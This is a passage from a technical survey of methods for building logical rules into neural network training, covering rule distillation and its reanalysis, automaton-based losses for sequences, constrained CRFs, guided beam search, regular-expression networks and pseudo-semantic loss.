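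The student mostly predicts each tag separately, so it can't represent a link between two tags. Suppose that for each word of a two-word name, it splits its probability evenly between person and organisation. The teacher scores both words together and gives each consistent reading a probability of 0.5. This is still an even split for each word, which the student already predicts. Imitation therefore gives no gradient, and the student keeps half its probability on readings that mix the two types. Semantic loss has the same problem with "exactly one of two" and independent outputs.

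Hu and colleagues added a soft rule that corresponding items in a list should have the same type. In "1. Juventus, 2. Barcelona", the second item should be an organisation because the first one is. The rule's truth value is 1 minus the distance between the types predicted for an item and its counterpart. This distance can reach √2, although they state that it lies between 0 and 1, so the truth value can be negative. The projection still works in that case. Only about 1.7% of names occur in lists, and the rule added 0.07 points for the teacher and 0.13 for the student. A student that reads one sentence at a time cannot use a counterpart in another sentence.

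Such rules also make the teacher harder to compute. With four types of name, four positions and one tag for all other words, there are 17 tags, so a 20-word sentence has about 4 × 10²⁴ possible tag sequences. Hu and colleagues used a different technique for each kind of link:

- For rules about neighbouring tags, they used dynamic programming. The algorithm moves through the sentence and keeps one running total per tag, which is the combined weight of all sequences so far that end in that tag. Each step involves only 17 × 17 pairs. A similar pass from the end of the sentence then gives the teacher's probabilities for every word.
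- For lists, they used Gibbs sampling, which draws a new tag for one word at a time while holding the others fixed. After many rounds, the share of draws in which a word gets a certain tag approximates the teacher's probability.
- For rules that link several examples, they put the linked examples into the same batch. If a group became too large, they dropped some of the links at random.

### A reanalysis with 100 random seeds

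Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same method can give different results. In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) trained the plain review network 100 times on SST2's sentence labels, changing only the random seed. Its accuracy ranged from 83.47% to 87.20%, so a gain of 1.6 points between single runs could easily be luck.

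They then ran Hu and colleagues' published code with 100 seeds per method. For this comparison they followed the original set-up, which also uses labels for the phrases within each sentence.

| Method (accuracy in %) | 2016 figure | Average of 100 runs | Average on "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.2 | 87.66 | 80.25 |
| Distillation only | 88.8 | 87.97 | 82.17 |
| Projection only | 87.9 | 88.73 | 89.56 |
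| Both | 89.3 | 88.77 | 89.13 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the final projection. It raises accuracy by 9.3 points on the "A but B" sentences that the rule covers. These make up 11.5% of the test set, so this accounts for the whole overall gain of 1.07 points. Distillation adds 0.3 points by itself and almost nothing on top of projection. On "A but B" sentences, adding distillation to projection slightly lowers accuracy.

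Krishna and colleagues repeated the comparison without phrase labels. Distillation changed average accuracy from 85.98% to 86.11%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Projection raised it to 86.54%, which was significant. Projection helped less than before, perhaps because a network trained without phrase labels is worse at classifying clause B.

They also measured the KL divergence between each network's predictions and their projected versions on "A but B" sentences. If distillation had taught the network the rule, projection would change its predictions less than the plain network's. The average divergence was 0.27 for the plain network and 0.26 after distillation. This is stronger evidence than the accuracies, because the divergence directly measures how closely the predictions follow the rule. Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2022), in *An Analysis of Logic Rule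 Dissemination in Sentiment Classifiers*, criticise other work on this rule for relying on accuracy alone.

A network with better word representations learned much of the rule without being given it. ELMo (2018) uses a language model trained on millions of sentences to represent each word by a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. With ELMo vectors and no rule, the same convolutional network averaged 88.89% overall and 86.51% on "A but B" sentences, up from 85.98% and 78.69% for the plain network. The KL divergence fell to 0.13, and projection no longer gave a significant improvement.

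The architecture may explain part of this. The convolutional network detects short patterns of words and keeps only the strongest match for each pattern, wherever it occurs. It therefore has trouble representing whether a word comes before or after "but", however good its teacher is. After training with ELMo, the word vectors within A resembled each other, as did those within B, which gave the network a way to distinguish the two clauses.

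The reanalysis also found that the rule helps most on sentences that people find ambiguous. Krishna and colleagues asked nine people to rate each of the 447 test sentences that contained "A but B" or a negation. Some were hard to classify, such as "the fight scenes are fun, but it grows tedious", which seven of the nine rated neutral. As the researchers removed more ambiguous sentences, projection helped less, and on the clearest "A but B" sentences it lowered average accuracy. ELMo kept its advantage at every level of ambiguity, with 93.14% accuracy against 87.55% on the clearest sentences of both kinds.

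These results refute the claim that distillation transferred the "but" rule into this network on SST2. The projection itself worked better than the 2016 figures had suggested. Krishna and colleagues didn't retest the results on names, although there too most of the gain was in the teacher. They also used all the labels, so they didn't test whether distillation helps when labels are scarce.

Gupta, Robles-Kelly and Bouadjenek (2020) found a somewhat larger effect in *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning*. In their experiments, distillation raised accuracy on SST2 from 87.7% to 88.4%, and from 79.0% to 82.9% on "A but B" sentences, but they give no average over seeds for SST2. On the other film reviews, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 82.0%, and on product reviews it fell from 84.7% to 84.4%. Both changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements.

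Gupta and colleagues also tried deleting everything before "but", which gave 88.7% accuracy on SST2's "A but B" sentences, close to what projection achieves. On product reviews, the same deletion lowered accuracy on such sentences from 73.1% to 69.2%, so the rule may be less reliable there. The researchers object that distillation fixes a rule in the weights, so changing the rule means retraining the network.

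### Learning how far to trust each rule

In the original method, people have to write every rule in full and choose its confidence by hand. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks with Massive Learned Knowledge*, let the system learn both the rules and their confidences from the sentence labels. Their system splits a review into clauses, and a small network estimates whether each clause agrees with the next, opposes it as the main point, or opposes it as a side remark. This network learns from the teacher, just as the student does. They call this mutual distillation because information flows both ways between the student and the rules.

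They also added more than 3,000 rules about negation, one for each word with a clear sentiment. For example, if "good" occurs within four words after "not", the clause is probably negative. Training adjusts each rule's confidence to raise the teacher's probability for the correct label, so unreliable rules lose influence. The rules for "enough" and "good" had some of the highest confidence values among positive words.

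On SST2 without phrase labels, accuracy was 86.6% for the base network, 87.2% for the student and 88.0% for the teacher. The best of the 100 plain networks in the later reanalysis also reached 87.2% by chance, so the student's gain is weak evidence that distillation helps. The teacher scored higher than any of the plain networks.

*Neural Compatibility Modeling with Attentive Knowledge Distillation* (2018) applies a similar idea to predicting which clothes go together, with an attention network that sets the weight of each rule. *LogicMP* (2023) computes the teacher differently. To handle rules that link many outputs, it uses a layer that repeatedly adjusts each prediction based on the others, and the layer's results become the student's targets.

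### When the labels themselves break the rules

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics*, applied rule distillation to training labels that came from paid online workers and contained many mistakes. Their method first estimates each true label by combining the network's prediction with the workers' answers, giving more weight to reliable workers. It then projects this estimate onto the rules and trains the network on a mix of the original and projected estimates. It also uses this mix to re-estimate each worker's reliability.

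They used the "but" rule for reviews and rules about neighbouring tags for names, and averaged over 50 and 30 runs respectively.

| Training (results in %) | Reviews, accuracy | Names, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, no rules | 78.47 | 60.11 |
| Student | 78.85 | 62.69 |
| Teacher | 79.22 | 64.06 |
| Student with worse rules | 78.79 | 50.71 |
| Teacher with worse rules | 78.79 | 1.23 |
| Correct labels, no rules | 79.26 | 72.98 |

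For reviews, the student gained 0.4 points, which is statistically significant but about as small as the gain Krishna and colleagues found. For names, the student gained 2.6 points, the best evidence among these experiments that distillation can help a network that doesn't use the rules at prediction. The rules probably helped by correcting the labels. On the training data, the F1 of the estimated labels rose from 75.28 to 79.14. In most of the experiments with semantic loss, every label already obeys the rule, so the rule can't help in this way.

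The "worse rules" show what happens when a rule is wrong. For reviews, Chen and colleagues replaced "but" with "however", a weaker sign of a change in sentiment, and the results changed little. For names, they allowed each kind of tag only one kind of predecessor. For example, I-ORG could follow B-ORG but not another I-ORG, which excludes many longer names. The teacher became useless, with an F1 of 1.23, but the student fell only to 50.71 because it keeps less of a rule than the teacher does, whether the rule is good or bad.

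### Teachers that read the rule

With language models, the teacher can be the same model with the rule written into its prompt. In *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a student that sees only the question to imitate a teacher that sees both the question and the rule. The method needs no logical formula or projection, so it also works for rules that are hard to formalise. However, the teacher is limited by how well the model understands the text of the rule. To improve the teacher, Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on a few corrected examples with the rule in the prompt.

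One of their rules required a 13-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful questions, even when prompted to play a role, but still answer harmless ones. The table shows the average of these two success rates over five runs.

| Model (results in %) | 8 training examples | 64 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples without the rule | 64.9 | 76.0 |
| Student | 74.6 | 82.4 |
| Teacher, with the rule in its prompt | 90.7 | 85.9 |

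The student learned more from the teacher than from the examples alone but still did worse than the teacher, as in the earlier work. On an invented arithmetic operation (add two numbers, then add 1), the student got 97.4% right after 32 examples when it was trained to match both the teacher's output probabilities and its internal signals, and 28.2% when it was trained to match only the output probabilities. Yang and colleagues used models that are now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

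The general approach has since become common under the name self-distillation. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which the student writes an answer and the teacher, a copy of the same model given extra information, rescores it word by word. The extra information can be a worked example or feedback on the answer. In *RISED* (2026), which trains models to act as agents, it is a set of rubrics, or written criteria for good behaviour. Only the teacher sees the rubrics, and the student is tested without them.

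These methods also differ in whether the teacher changes during training. Hu and colleagues rebuilt it from the student at every step, while Yang and colleagues kept it fixed. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the options on a task that requires arithmetic in base 9, with a teacher that is given a complete model answer. With a fixed teacher, the trained student wrote 7% of its calculations in base 9. When the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's, the share rose to 89%. But when the teacher was given only the final result, it didn't calculate in base 9 itself, and the student's share stayed below 4% however quickly the teacher changed.

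## Regular expressions and temporal rules over sequences

Most of the rules so far apply to outputs of a fixed size, such as ten classes or a 12-by-12 map. When outputs can be any length, such as a patient's path through a hospital, a finite automaton can replace the circuit used in semantic loss.

### From a rule to matrices

In temporal logic, the rule "every a needs a later b" is written G(a → F b), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". To turn it into an automaton, one can track what the rest of the sequence must still satisfy. At the start, this is the rule itself. Reading an a adds the requirement that a b come later, reading a b removes that requirement, and reading a c changes nothing. Only two sets of requirements can arise, and they are the two states from the first section, "nothing pending" and "pending".

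A regular expression takes a different route to the same automaton. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Cold-Start and Interpretability*, use three standard steps:

1. Build a small automaton for each piece of the expression and join them. The result may allow several next states for the same symbol.
2. Treat each set of states that the automaton could be in as a single new state, so that every symbol leads to exactly one next state.
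3. Merge states that accept exactly the same continuations.

Regular expressions can describe slightly more than this temporal logic, which, as Umili and colleagues point out, covers only the "star-free" regular languages. For example, "the number of a's is even" has a two-state automaton and a short regular expression, `([bc]|a[bc]*a)*`, but no formula in the logic can express it.

An automaton reads definite symbols, while a network outputs probabilities. DeepDFA, the system of Umili and colleagues, bridges this gap with matrices. Each symbol gets a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row i and column j if the symbol takes the automaton from state i to state j. Instead of a single current state, DeepDFA keeps a list of probabilities, one per state, and updates it at each step:

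new list = sum over all symbols of (probability of the symbol) × (old list × matrix of the symbol).

The probability that the automaton accepts is the total probability of its accepting states at the end of the sequence. The calculation uses only multiplication and addition, so gradients can pass through it to the network.

Mezini and colleagues use this method for models that also decide when a sequence ends. They add an "end" symbol and two final states. The state becomes "accepted" if the sequence ends while nothing is pending and "failed" if it ends while a b is pending. Later symbols don't change the final state. One of their examples has four steps, and the most likely symbols are a, b, b, b. The table shows the probability of each symbol at each step and of each state afterwards.

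| Step | a / b / c / end | Nothing pending | Pending | Accepted | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 / 0 / 0.01 / 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 / 0.82 / 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 / 0 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.75 / 0.05 / 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

At step 2, for instance, there are two ways to reach "nothing pending". Either a b was pending and came (0.99 × 0.82), or nothing was pending and the next symbol was b or c (0.01 × 0.87). These two probabilities sum to 0.82. After four steps, the acceptance probability is only 0.17 because the sequence has probably not ended, although its most likely symbols contain no unanswered a.

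This calculation is exact if the network predicts each step independently, as when it labels a series of photographs one by one. The semantic loss of the rule is then the negative logarithm of the acceptance probability. The amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the sequence, because all sequences that lead to the same state share one running total.

### Safety and liveness

Logicians call a rule that forbids something, such as "a never occurs", a safety rule. Its automaton has a failing state, so every violation happens at a definite step.

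Liveness rules require something to happen eventually. In the automaton for "*a* must occur at least once", every state can reach acceptance, so an unfinished sequence can't permanently violate the rule, but it permanently satisfies the rule once *a* occurs. "Every *a* needs a later *b*" is harder still, because an unfinished sequence can neither permanently satisfy nor permanently violate it.

The end symbol changes this by making stopping a step like any other. If the model ends the sequence while a b is pending, it makes an irreversible mistake at a definite step, and training can penalise it there. For a liveness rule, this is the only step that training can penalise, so a model that delays the b for 50 steps gets no penalty for the delay itself.

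### A loss for the next symbol and a loss for whole sequences

Mezini and colleagues propose two losses for autoregressive models, which generate a sequence one symbol at a time, each conditioned on those before it. Either loss can be added to the usual loss for predicting the next symbol.

The local loss goes through a training sequence step by step. At each step, it adds up the probability that the model gives to next symbols leading to a failing state. It takes the negative logarithm of what remains and averages the results over the sequence. For the training sequence c, a, c, b, end, their example gives:

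| Symbols so far | State | Probability of "end" | Irreversible violation | −ln(1 − violation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing pending | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| c | nothing pending | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| c a | pending | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.163 |
| c a c | pending | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.223 |
| c a c b | nothing pending | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.0771. Calculating it takes little compute because the model continues from the true preceding symbols instead of generating its own sequence, so the loss gives little information about what happens after the model's own mistakes. A local loss of zero also doesn't guarantee a valid sequence, since a model can avoid every failing state by never outputting "end". If a noisy training sequence has already broken a safety rule, every next symbol counts as a violation and the formula gives an infinite loss, so an implementation has to cap or skip such steps.

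The global loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a whole generated sequence obeys the rule. Computing it exactly would require going through every possible sequence, because each prediction depends on the symbols before it. With 16 activities and 20 steps, there are about 10²⁴ sequences. Mezini and colleagues therefore sample a few complete sequences and average their acceptance probabilities.

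Ordinary sampling would block the gradient, just as rounding does, so they use the Gumbel-softmax method instead:

sampled vector = softmax((ln y + G) / τ),

where y is the list of predicted probabilities, G is a list of random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature. Picking the largest entry of ln y + G would be an exact random draw from y. The softmax replaces this hard choice with a smooth one. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.2 and −0.4. The second symbol then has the largest sum. At τ = 1 the sampled vector is (0.33, 0.59, 0.08), and at τ = 0.2 it is (0.05, 0.95, 0.00), which is close to a definite symbol but still changes smoothly with y. The model takes this vector as its next input and continues.

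In their example, three sampled sequences are close to these definite ones:

- a, b, b, b has an acceptance probability of 0.17, as calculated above.
- a, c, b, end obeys the rule and has 0.80.
- a, a, end, b ends while a b is pending and has 0.02.

The average is 0.33, and the global loss is 1.11.

The global loss applies to any rule and trains the model on its own output, which the model also has to continue from when it is used. It is slower, because every training step requires generating whole sequences, and its gradient is noisier. Both losses need more computation when the vocabulary is large, although one can map all symbols that the rule doesn't mention to a single symbol. Mezini and colleagues also tried STLnet, an existing teacher–student method that corrects predicted signals to fit a temporal formula, but it ran out of memory on their rules.

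### Predicting business processes

They tested both losses on records of real processes: treatment of sepsis patients, closed problem reports from the BPI Challenge 2013, and travel permits from the BPI Challenge 2020. The model sees roughly the first half of a case and predicts the remaining activities. The datasets have 16, 7 and 51 kinds of activity and 39, 7 and 56 rules, respectively. Joining each dataset's rules with "and" gives automata with only 10, 6 and 13 states.

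To simulate bad records, Mezini and colleagues replaced up to 40% of the activities in the training data with random ones. At that level, only 4.4% of the sepsis training sequences still obeyed all the rules. A recurrent network trained without a logic loss produced valid sequences 58.9% of the time. With the local loss, it did so 97.8% to 98.8% of the time, depending on the weight of the loss. With the global loss, the rate was above 99%, except at the smallest weight, where it was 92.4%.

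The next table shows results for transformers trained on data with 40% noise. Similarity is higher when fewer insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps would turn the prediction into the true sequence. The logic loss has a weight of 0.75 in the local runs and 0.25 in the global ones.

| Data (results in %) | Valid: no logic loss | Valid: local | Valid: global | Similarity: no logic loss | Similarity: local | Similarity: global |
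|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 63.2 | 98.9 | 95.1 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 70.8 |
| Problem reports | 91.6 | 98.6 | 100 | 91.5 | 92.9 | 86.4 |
| Travel permits | 85.4 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 85.9 |

Mezini and colleagues' conclusion that the gain in validity doesn't lower similarity holds for the local loss in this table, but on the problem reports the global loss lowered similarity by 5 points. With the recurrent network and the same weights, similarity fell from 91.1% to 81.9%. As with semantic loss on paths, the easiest valid output is often wrong, so a heavy global loss can lower similarity further. On the sepsis data with 10% noise, a weight of 0.95 made every prediction valid but reduced similarity from 73.9% to 52.2%.

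The experiment also favoured the rules. Mezini and colleagues mined them from the test set, keeping patterns that at least 85% of its sequences followed. They then removed every rule-breaking sequence from the training and test data. The rules therefore carried information about the test sequences, and no correct answer broke a rule. The models without a logic loss used the same filtered data, so the comparison still shows that the losses make a network follow its rules. It is weaker evidence that rules written in advance by a process manager would improve predictions.

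The benefit also depends on the noise. With 10% noise, the recurrent network already produced valid sequences more than 99% of the time on two of the three datasets. The rules helped most where random errors had destroyed the pattern that the rules describe, much as rules helped with the unreliable crowd labels in Chen and colleagues' work.

### Reinforcement-learning policies

*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the global loss to agents that learn from recorded behaviour. Such an agent can't try out actions during training, so it can't discover which are unsafe. The recorded states, actions and rewards form a sequence that an autoregressive model can learn to continue.

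The test environment is a small grid with walls, bombs and goal cells. One rule is "never enter a bomb cell", and the other adds "eventually reach a goal". The experiments trained a Decision Transformer, which chooses actions conditioned on the reward it should obtain, and a Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states, actions and rewards together.

| Model and rule (share of valid runs in %) | Without logic loss | With logic loss |
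|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, avoid bombs | 0 | 100 |
| Decision Transformer, avoid bombs and reach a goal | 0 | 100 |
| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs | 35.3 | 49.9 |
| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs and reach a goal | 1.8 | 4.7 |

The perfect results needed a logic weight of 0.8. At 0.4 or below, the Decision Transformer still hit a bomb every time. At 0.6 it satisfied the first rule by avoiding the bombs, but it never reached a goal. Rates of exactly 0 and 100% suggest that each trained agent took much the same route in every run, so these figures may reflect very few distinct outcomes.

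The Trajectory Transformer gained far less, and Ansarifard and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. With the logic loss for the second rule, it reached a goal more often than without it, but it hit bombs in 65.0% of runs, compared with 64.7%. These are early results on one grid with three training runs per setting.

### Adding memory to a conditional random field

When the output length is known, as in tagging the words of a sentence, building the automaton into the output layer can give forbidden sequences zero probability. Papay, Klinger and Padó (2021) do this for conditional random fields (CRFs), a common output layer for tagging, in *Constraining Linear-Chain CRFs to Regular Languages*.

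A CRF scores a whole sequence of tags by adding one number for each tag at its position and one for each pair of neighbouring tags. A softmax over all possible sequences turns these scores into probabilities. Because only neighbouring tags interact, dynamic programming can find the best sequence and compute the sum that the softmax needs in time proportional to the sentence's length. For the same reason, an ordinary CRF can forbid c directly after a, but it can't require a b somewhere after every a. The numbers added for the last tag depend on no other tag except the one before it, so they can't penalise a sequence in which an earlier a has no b after it.

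Papay and colleagues solve this by putting the automaton's state into the tag. Each new tag is one arrow of the automaton, consisting of a state, a symbol and the next state. For "every a needs a later b", the three symbols turn into six tags:

- from "nothing pending": a leads to "pending", while b and c stay in "nothing pending"
- from "pending": b leads to "nothing pending", while a and c stay in "pending"

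Two tags may be neighbours only if the first ends in the state where the second starts. The sequence's first tag must start in "nothing pending", and its last tag must end there. The sequence "a c" would end in "pending", so it gets zero probability, while "a c b" is allowed. Every condition concerns a single tag or a pair of neighbours, so the usual algorithms work unchanged. The larger tag set makes them slower, because their running time grows with the square of the number of tags.

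#### Training with the rule or adding it afterwards

One can train a constrained CRF directly, or train an ordinary CRF and add the automaton only at prediction. Papay and colleagues prove that, if all true sequences obey the rule and both methods find their best weights, constrained training gives the data at least as high a likelihood as ordinary training with the rule added later. This is because both methods predict with the constrained distribution, but only constrained training chooses its weights to fit it.

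A small example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose that for one input the correct output is "acd" 40% of the time, "bcd" 30% and "bce" 30%, and no other output is allowed. An ordinary CRF sees a c in the middle every time, so the first and last symbols have no way to influence each other. It learns that a comes first with probability 0.4 and that d comes last with probability 0.7, and multiplies:

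| Output | True share | Ordinary CRF | Rule added at prediction | Trained with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acd | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| bcd | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| bce | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| ace | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Applying the rule only at prediction removes "ace" and rescales the probabilities of the remaining sequences, but the most probable output is still "bcd" instead of "acd". Training with the constraint makes "acd" the most probable output.

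The gap can grow with sequence length. In a second test, the correct output is "ac" repeated k times with probability 3/4, or "bc" repeated k times with probability 1/4. An ordinary CRF again treats the repeated choices as independent, so adding the rule after training gives the first output odds of 3^k to 1 instead of 3 to 1, which is 243 to 1 at k = 5.

The difference was much smaller on real text. Papay and colleagues used semantic role labelling, in which a network marks who did what to whom, when and where. For each event, a core role such as the agent may occur only once, and a phrase that continues a role must come after the phrase it continues. An automaton for all the rules would need more than 4.6 billion states, because it must record which of many roles have occurred. Dropping rare roles and some of the rules reduced it to 672 states and 2,592 tags. The scores are averages over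 five runs with a RoBERTa language model beneath the CRF.

| Model | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CRF, reduced set of roles | 86.63 |
| Ordinary CRF, all roles | 87.27 |
| Reduced set, rule added at prediction | 87.20 |
| Reduced set, trained with the rule | 87.51 |

Training with the rule scored a statistically significant 0.3 points higher than adding the rule only at prediction. The ordinary CRFs broke the rules in only about 0.8% of sentences, so there were few violations to correct. Training with the rule can also help on the other sentences, as in the "acd" example, where it changes the choice between two allowed outputs. However, the model that used the rule only at prediction did no better than an ordinary CRF with all the roles, so shrinking the automaton cancelled out most of the gain from the rule.

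### Automaton-guided beam search

The dynamic programming behind a CRF doesn't work for an autoregressive model, whose predictions depend on everything that came before. Such models often use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising partial sequences and extends them step by step. *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) uses the automaton to guide this search without changing the trained network.

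Before the search, their algorithm calculates how many steps each state is from acceptance. During the search, it blocks any symbol that would leave the automaton more steps from acceptance than remain. This turns a liveness rule into one with a deadline. In the running example, "pending" is two steps from acceptance, because b and then "end" must follow. With two steps left and a b pending, the algorithm blocks everything except b. As the deadline approaches, it also raises the scores of symbols that bring the automaton closer to acceptance, so that the required symbols don't all come at the end.

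Collura and colleagues prove that the search always returns a sequence that obeys the rule if one fits within the length limit. Neither of the losses of Mezini and colleagues guarantees that the output obeys the rule. But the search may miss the most probable valid sequence, which is computationally hard to find in general.

They tested it on sequences of clothing photographs in which rules fix the order of dressing and exclude some combinations, such as sneakers with sandals. An ordinary image classifier labelled 91.0% of the items correctly and got 64.1% of the sequences entirely right. The guided search with ten partial sequences raised these figures to 95.6% and 80.7%. The test favours applying the rules at prediction, because all the true sequences obeyed them by design. Since this classifier judges each photograph separately, dynamic programming over the automaton's states could have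 found the best valid output exactly. The search is more useful for models that generate text. It made a language model use a list of words in a given order every time.

### A counting rule that failed on longer sequences

A network can follow a rule on every training sequence without having learned it in general. In *Gradient-based Inference for Networks with Output Constraints*, Lee, Mehta and colleagues (2017) trained a small recurrent network to rewrite strings made of the blocks "az" and "bz". Each "az" becomes "aaa" and each "bz" becomes "zb", so "bzazbz" becomes "zbaaazb".

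The network learned from 1,934 sequences of 2 to 20 symbols and reproduced all of them perfectly. Only 2,046 inputs exist in that length range, so it had probably seen nearly every one. On test sequences of 21 to 24 symbols, its outputs still consisted entirely of "aaa" and "zb" blocks, but they broke another rule, that the output must contain three times as many a's as the input.

The two rules need different amounts of memory. An automaton needs only a few states to check the blocks, however long the sequence is. The count depends on the input, and this network reads the whole input before it writes anything, so it has to store the number of a's in its 32 internal values. An automaton could check the count for one input, but a longer input may need a larger automaton.

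Lee and colleagues corrected the network at prediction time. A rule penalty on the training sequences wouldn't have helped, because the network already obeyed the rule on all of them. Their method measures how far the number of a's in the output is off, adjusts the weights slightly to make that output less likely, and tries again. It returns to the original weights for each new input. Within 100 attempts, it fixed the count for 65.2% of the failures. Accuracy on the failures rose from 75.2% to 82.4%, so an output with the right number of a's could still have them in the wrong places.

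### Regular expressions in place of labels

The rules above describe outputs. In text classification, people also write regular expressions that describe inputs. For instance, an airline customer's question that starts with "flights from" is probably a request for flights. Such an expression acts as a rough label for every text it matches, which is most useful when real labels are scarce.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Marrying Up Regular Expressions with Neural Networks*, compare three ways of giving this information to a recurrent network:

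- As an input: the network receives the label that the matching expressions suggest.
- As guidance for attention: an extra loss trains the network to give more weight to the words that the expression mentions, such as "flights" and "from".
- As a correction of the output: each label's score rises by a learned amount if an expression for that label matches.

In the first case, when Luo and colleagues attached the suggested label to every word, the network relied on it so heavily that it did about as well as the regular expressions alone. They therefore added the label only once, just before the final prediction.

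They tested the methods on ATIS, a set of questions to an airline information system, with 5, 10 or 20 examples per label and with all 4,978 training questions. The expressions clearly improved the network when examples were scarce and still helped with the full set. Writing the 54 expressions that identify the type of question took about an hour and a half. But the person who wrote them worked from the 20-example set and took lists such as city names from the full training data. Part of the gain in the 5-example tests therefore comes from information that the 5 examples did not contain.

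Jiang and colleagues convert regular expressions into a neural network. The network starts with the automaton's matrices and updates its state in the same way as DeepDFA, but training can then change the matrices' values. Storing a full matrix for every word in the vocabulary would take up far too much space, so they compress the matrices into smaller ones. They also link these to general-purpose word vectors, which lets the trained network treat similar words alike even if the expression lists only one of them.

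Before any training, such a network classifies about as well as the expressions. The table compares it with an ordinary recurrent network when no labelled examples are available. In the last two rows, the expressions label the training texts, and the network learns from those labels.

| Method (accuracy in %) | Airline questions | General questions | Spam messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions alone | 87.0 | 64.4 | 93.2 |
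| Network built from the expressions | 86.5 | 62.0 | 93.0 |
| Ordinary network, expressions correct its output | 30.7 | 27.5 | 30.4 |
| The same, trained on the expressions' labels | 83.0 | 65.0 | 93.1 |
| Rule distillation, trained on the expressions' labels | 85.7 | 64.6 | 93.5 |

Without any labels, none of these methods does much better than the regular expressions themselves, unsurprisingly, since the expressions are the only source of information about the classes. If plenty of unlabelled text is available, an ordinary network can catch up by training on the labels the expressions assign to it. Jiang and colleagues found that their network had the clearest advantage with a small number of real labels, where it significantly outperformed earlier ways of combining expressions and networks. With the full training sets, it performed about as well as those earlier methods.

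Jiang, Jin and Tu (2021), in *Neuralizing Regular Expressions for Slot Filling*, report the same pattern for marking details such as departure cities within a sentence. Their results are better with few or no training examples and similar with many. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Regular Expressions with Neural Networks via DFA*, also start from the automaton. Their motivation is industrial systems with thousands of handwritten rules that have become impossible to maintain. In all of this work, the expressions are a starting point or a hint, and once training on real labels begins, the network may depart from an expression wherever the labels contradict it.

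## Logical constraints in training language models

A language model is an autoregressive model whose symbols are tokens, which are words or parts of words. For some rules, a program can check each token as the model writes it. After `int x = 10; int r =`, for example, the next token may be x but not y, because the code hasn't defined y. Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, shows that ordinary training already includes the semantic loss for such rules. Suppose the model gives the correct variable a probability of 0.3, another defined variable 0.3 and an undefined one 0.4. The cross-entropy then splits into two parts:

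−ln 0.3 = −ln 0.6 − ln (0.3 ÷ 0.6), or 1.20 = 0.51 + 0.69.

The first part, 0.51, is the semantic loss for the rule "use a defined variable". The second part measures only the choice between the allowed tokens, like the loss in a semantic probabilistic layer. As long as the training texts obey the rule, training already penalises probability given to tokens that break it, and adding a semantic loss only increases the weight of that penalty.

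Kim proposes the opposite, dropping the first part and using a program to filter out forbidden tokens at prediction. The test used an artificial language with 61 variable names, 12 of them defined at any time. A model trained this way came within 0.0004 of the lowest possible loss with 11 numbers feeding its output layer. An ordinary model was 0.18 above the lowest possible loss with 32 numbers and 0.05 above with 64. Filtering the ordinary model's predictions did not close the gap at any size.

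### Why the exact loss is out of reach

Checking tokens one by one isn't enough for a rule about the whole text, such as "mention every item on the list". Computing the semantic loss for such a rule requires the total probability of all texts that obey it. Even much simpler probabilities under a language model are hard to compute.

If a model's outputs are independent, the probability that the tenth token is "b" can be read off directly. In a language model, this probability depends on the nine tokens before it, so computing it requires a sum over every possible beginning, of which there are about 2 × 10⁴² with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The probability that "b" appears anywhere in the text involves the same kind of sum. In general, computing the probability that a single output variable of an autoregressive model has a given value is #P-hard, so the difficulty remains even when the rule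 has a tiny circuit.

The running totals that make automata efficient don't help either, because a language model may continue two texts differently even when they leave the automaton in the same state. Mezini and colleagues therefore generated whole sequences with Gumbel-softmax sampling.

### Pseudo-semantic loss

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, also start from a sampled output, but they count exactly within a simplified distribution around it:

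1. The model generates an output.
2. For each position, the algorithm computes the probability of every possible symbol, given all the other symbols in the sample. The model itself only provides probabilities given the earlier symbols. The algorithm therefore evaluates every version of the sample that differs in one position and rescales the results to add up to 1.
3. It treats these probabilities as independent, puts them into the rule's circuit, and takes the negative logarithm of the result.

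Suppose a model predicts two yes/no labels in turn, and a rule requires exactly one "yes". The first label is "yes" half the time. The second is "yes" with probability 0.1 after a "yes" and 0.9 after a "no". Each of the two valid outputs then has a probability of 0.45, so the model obeys the rule 90% of the time.

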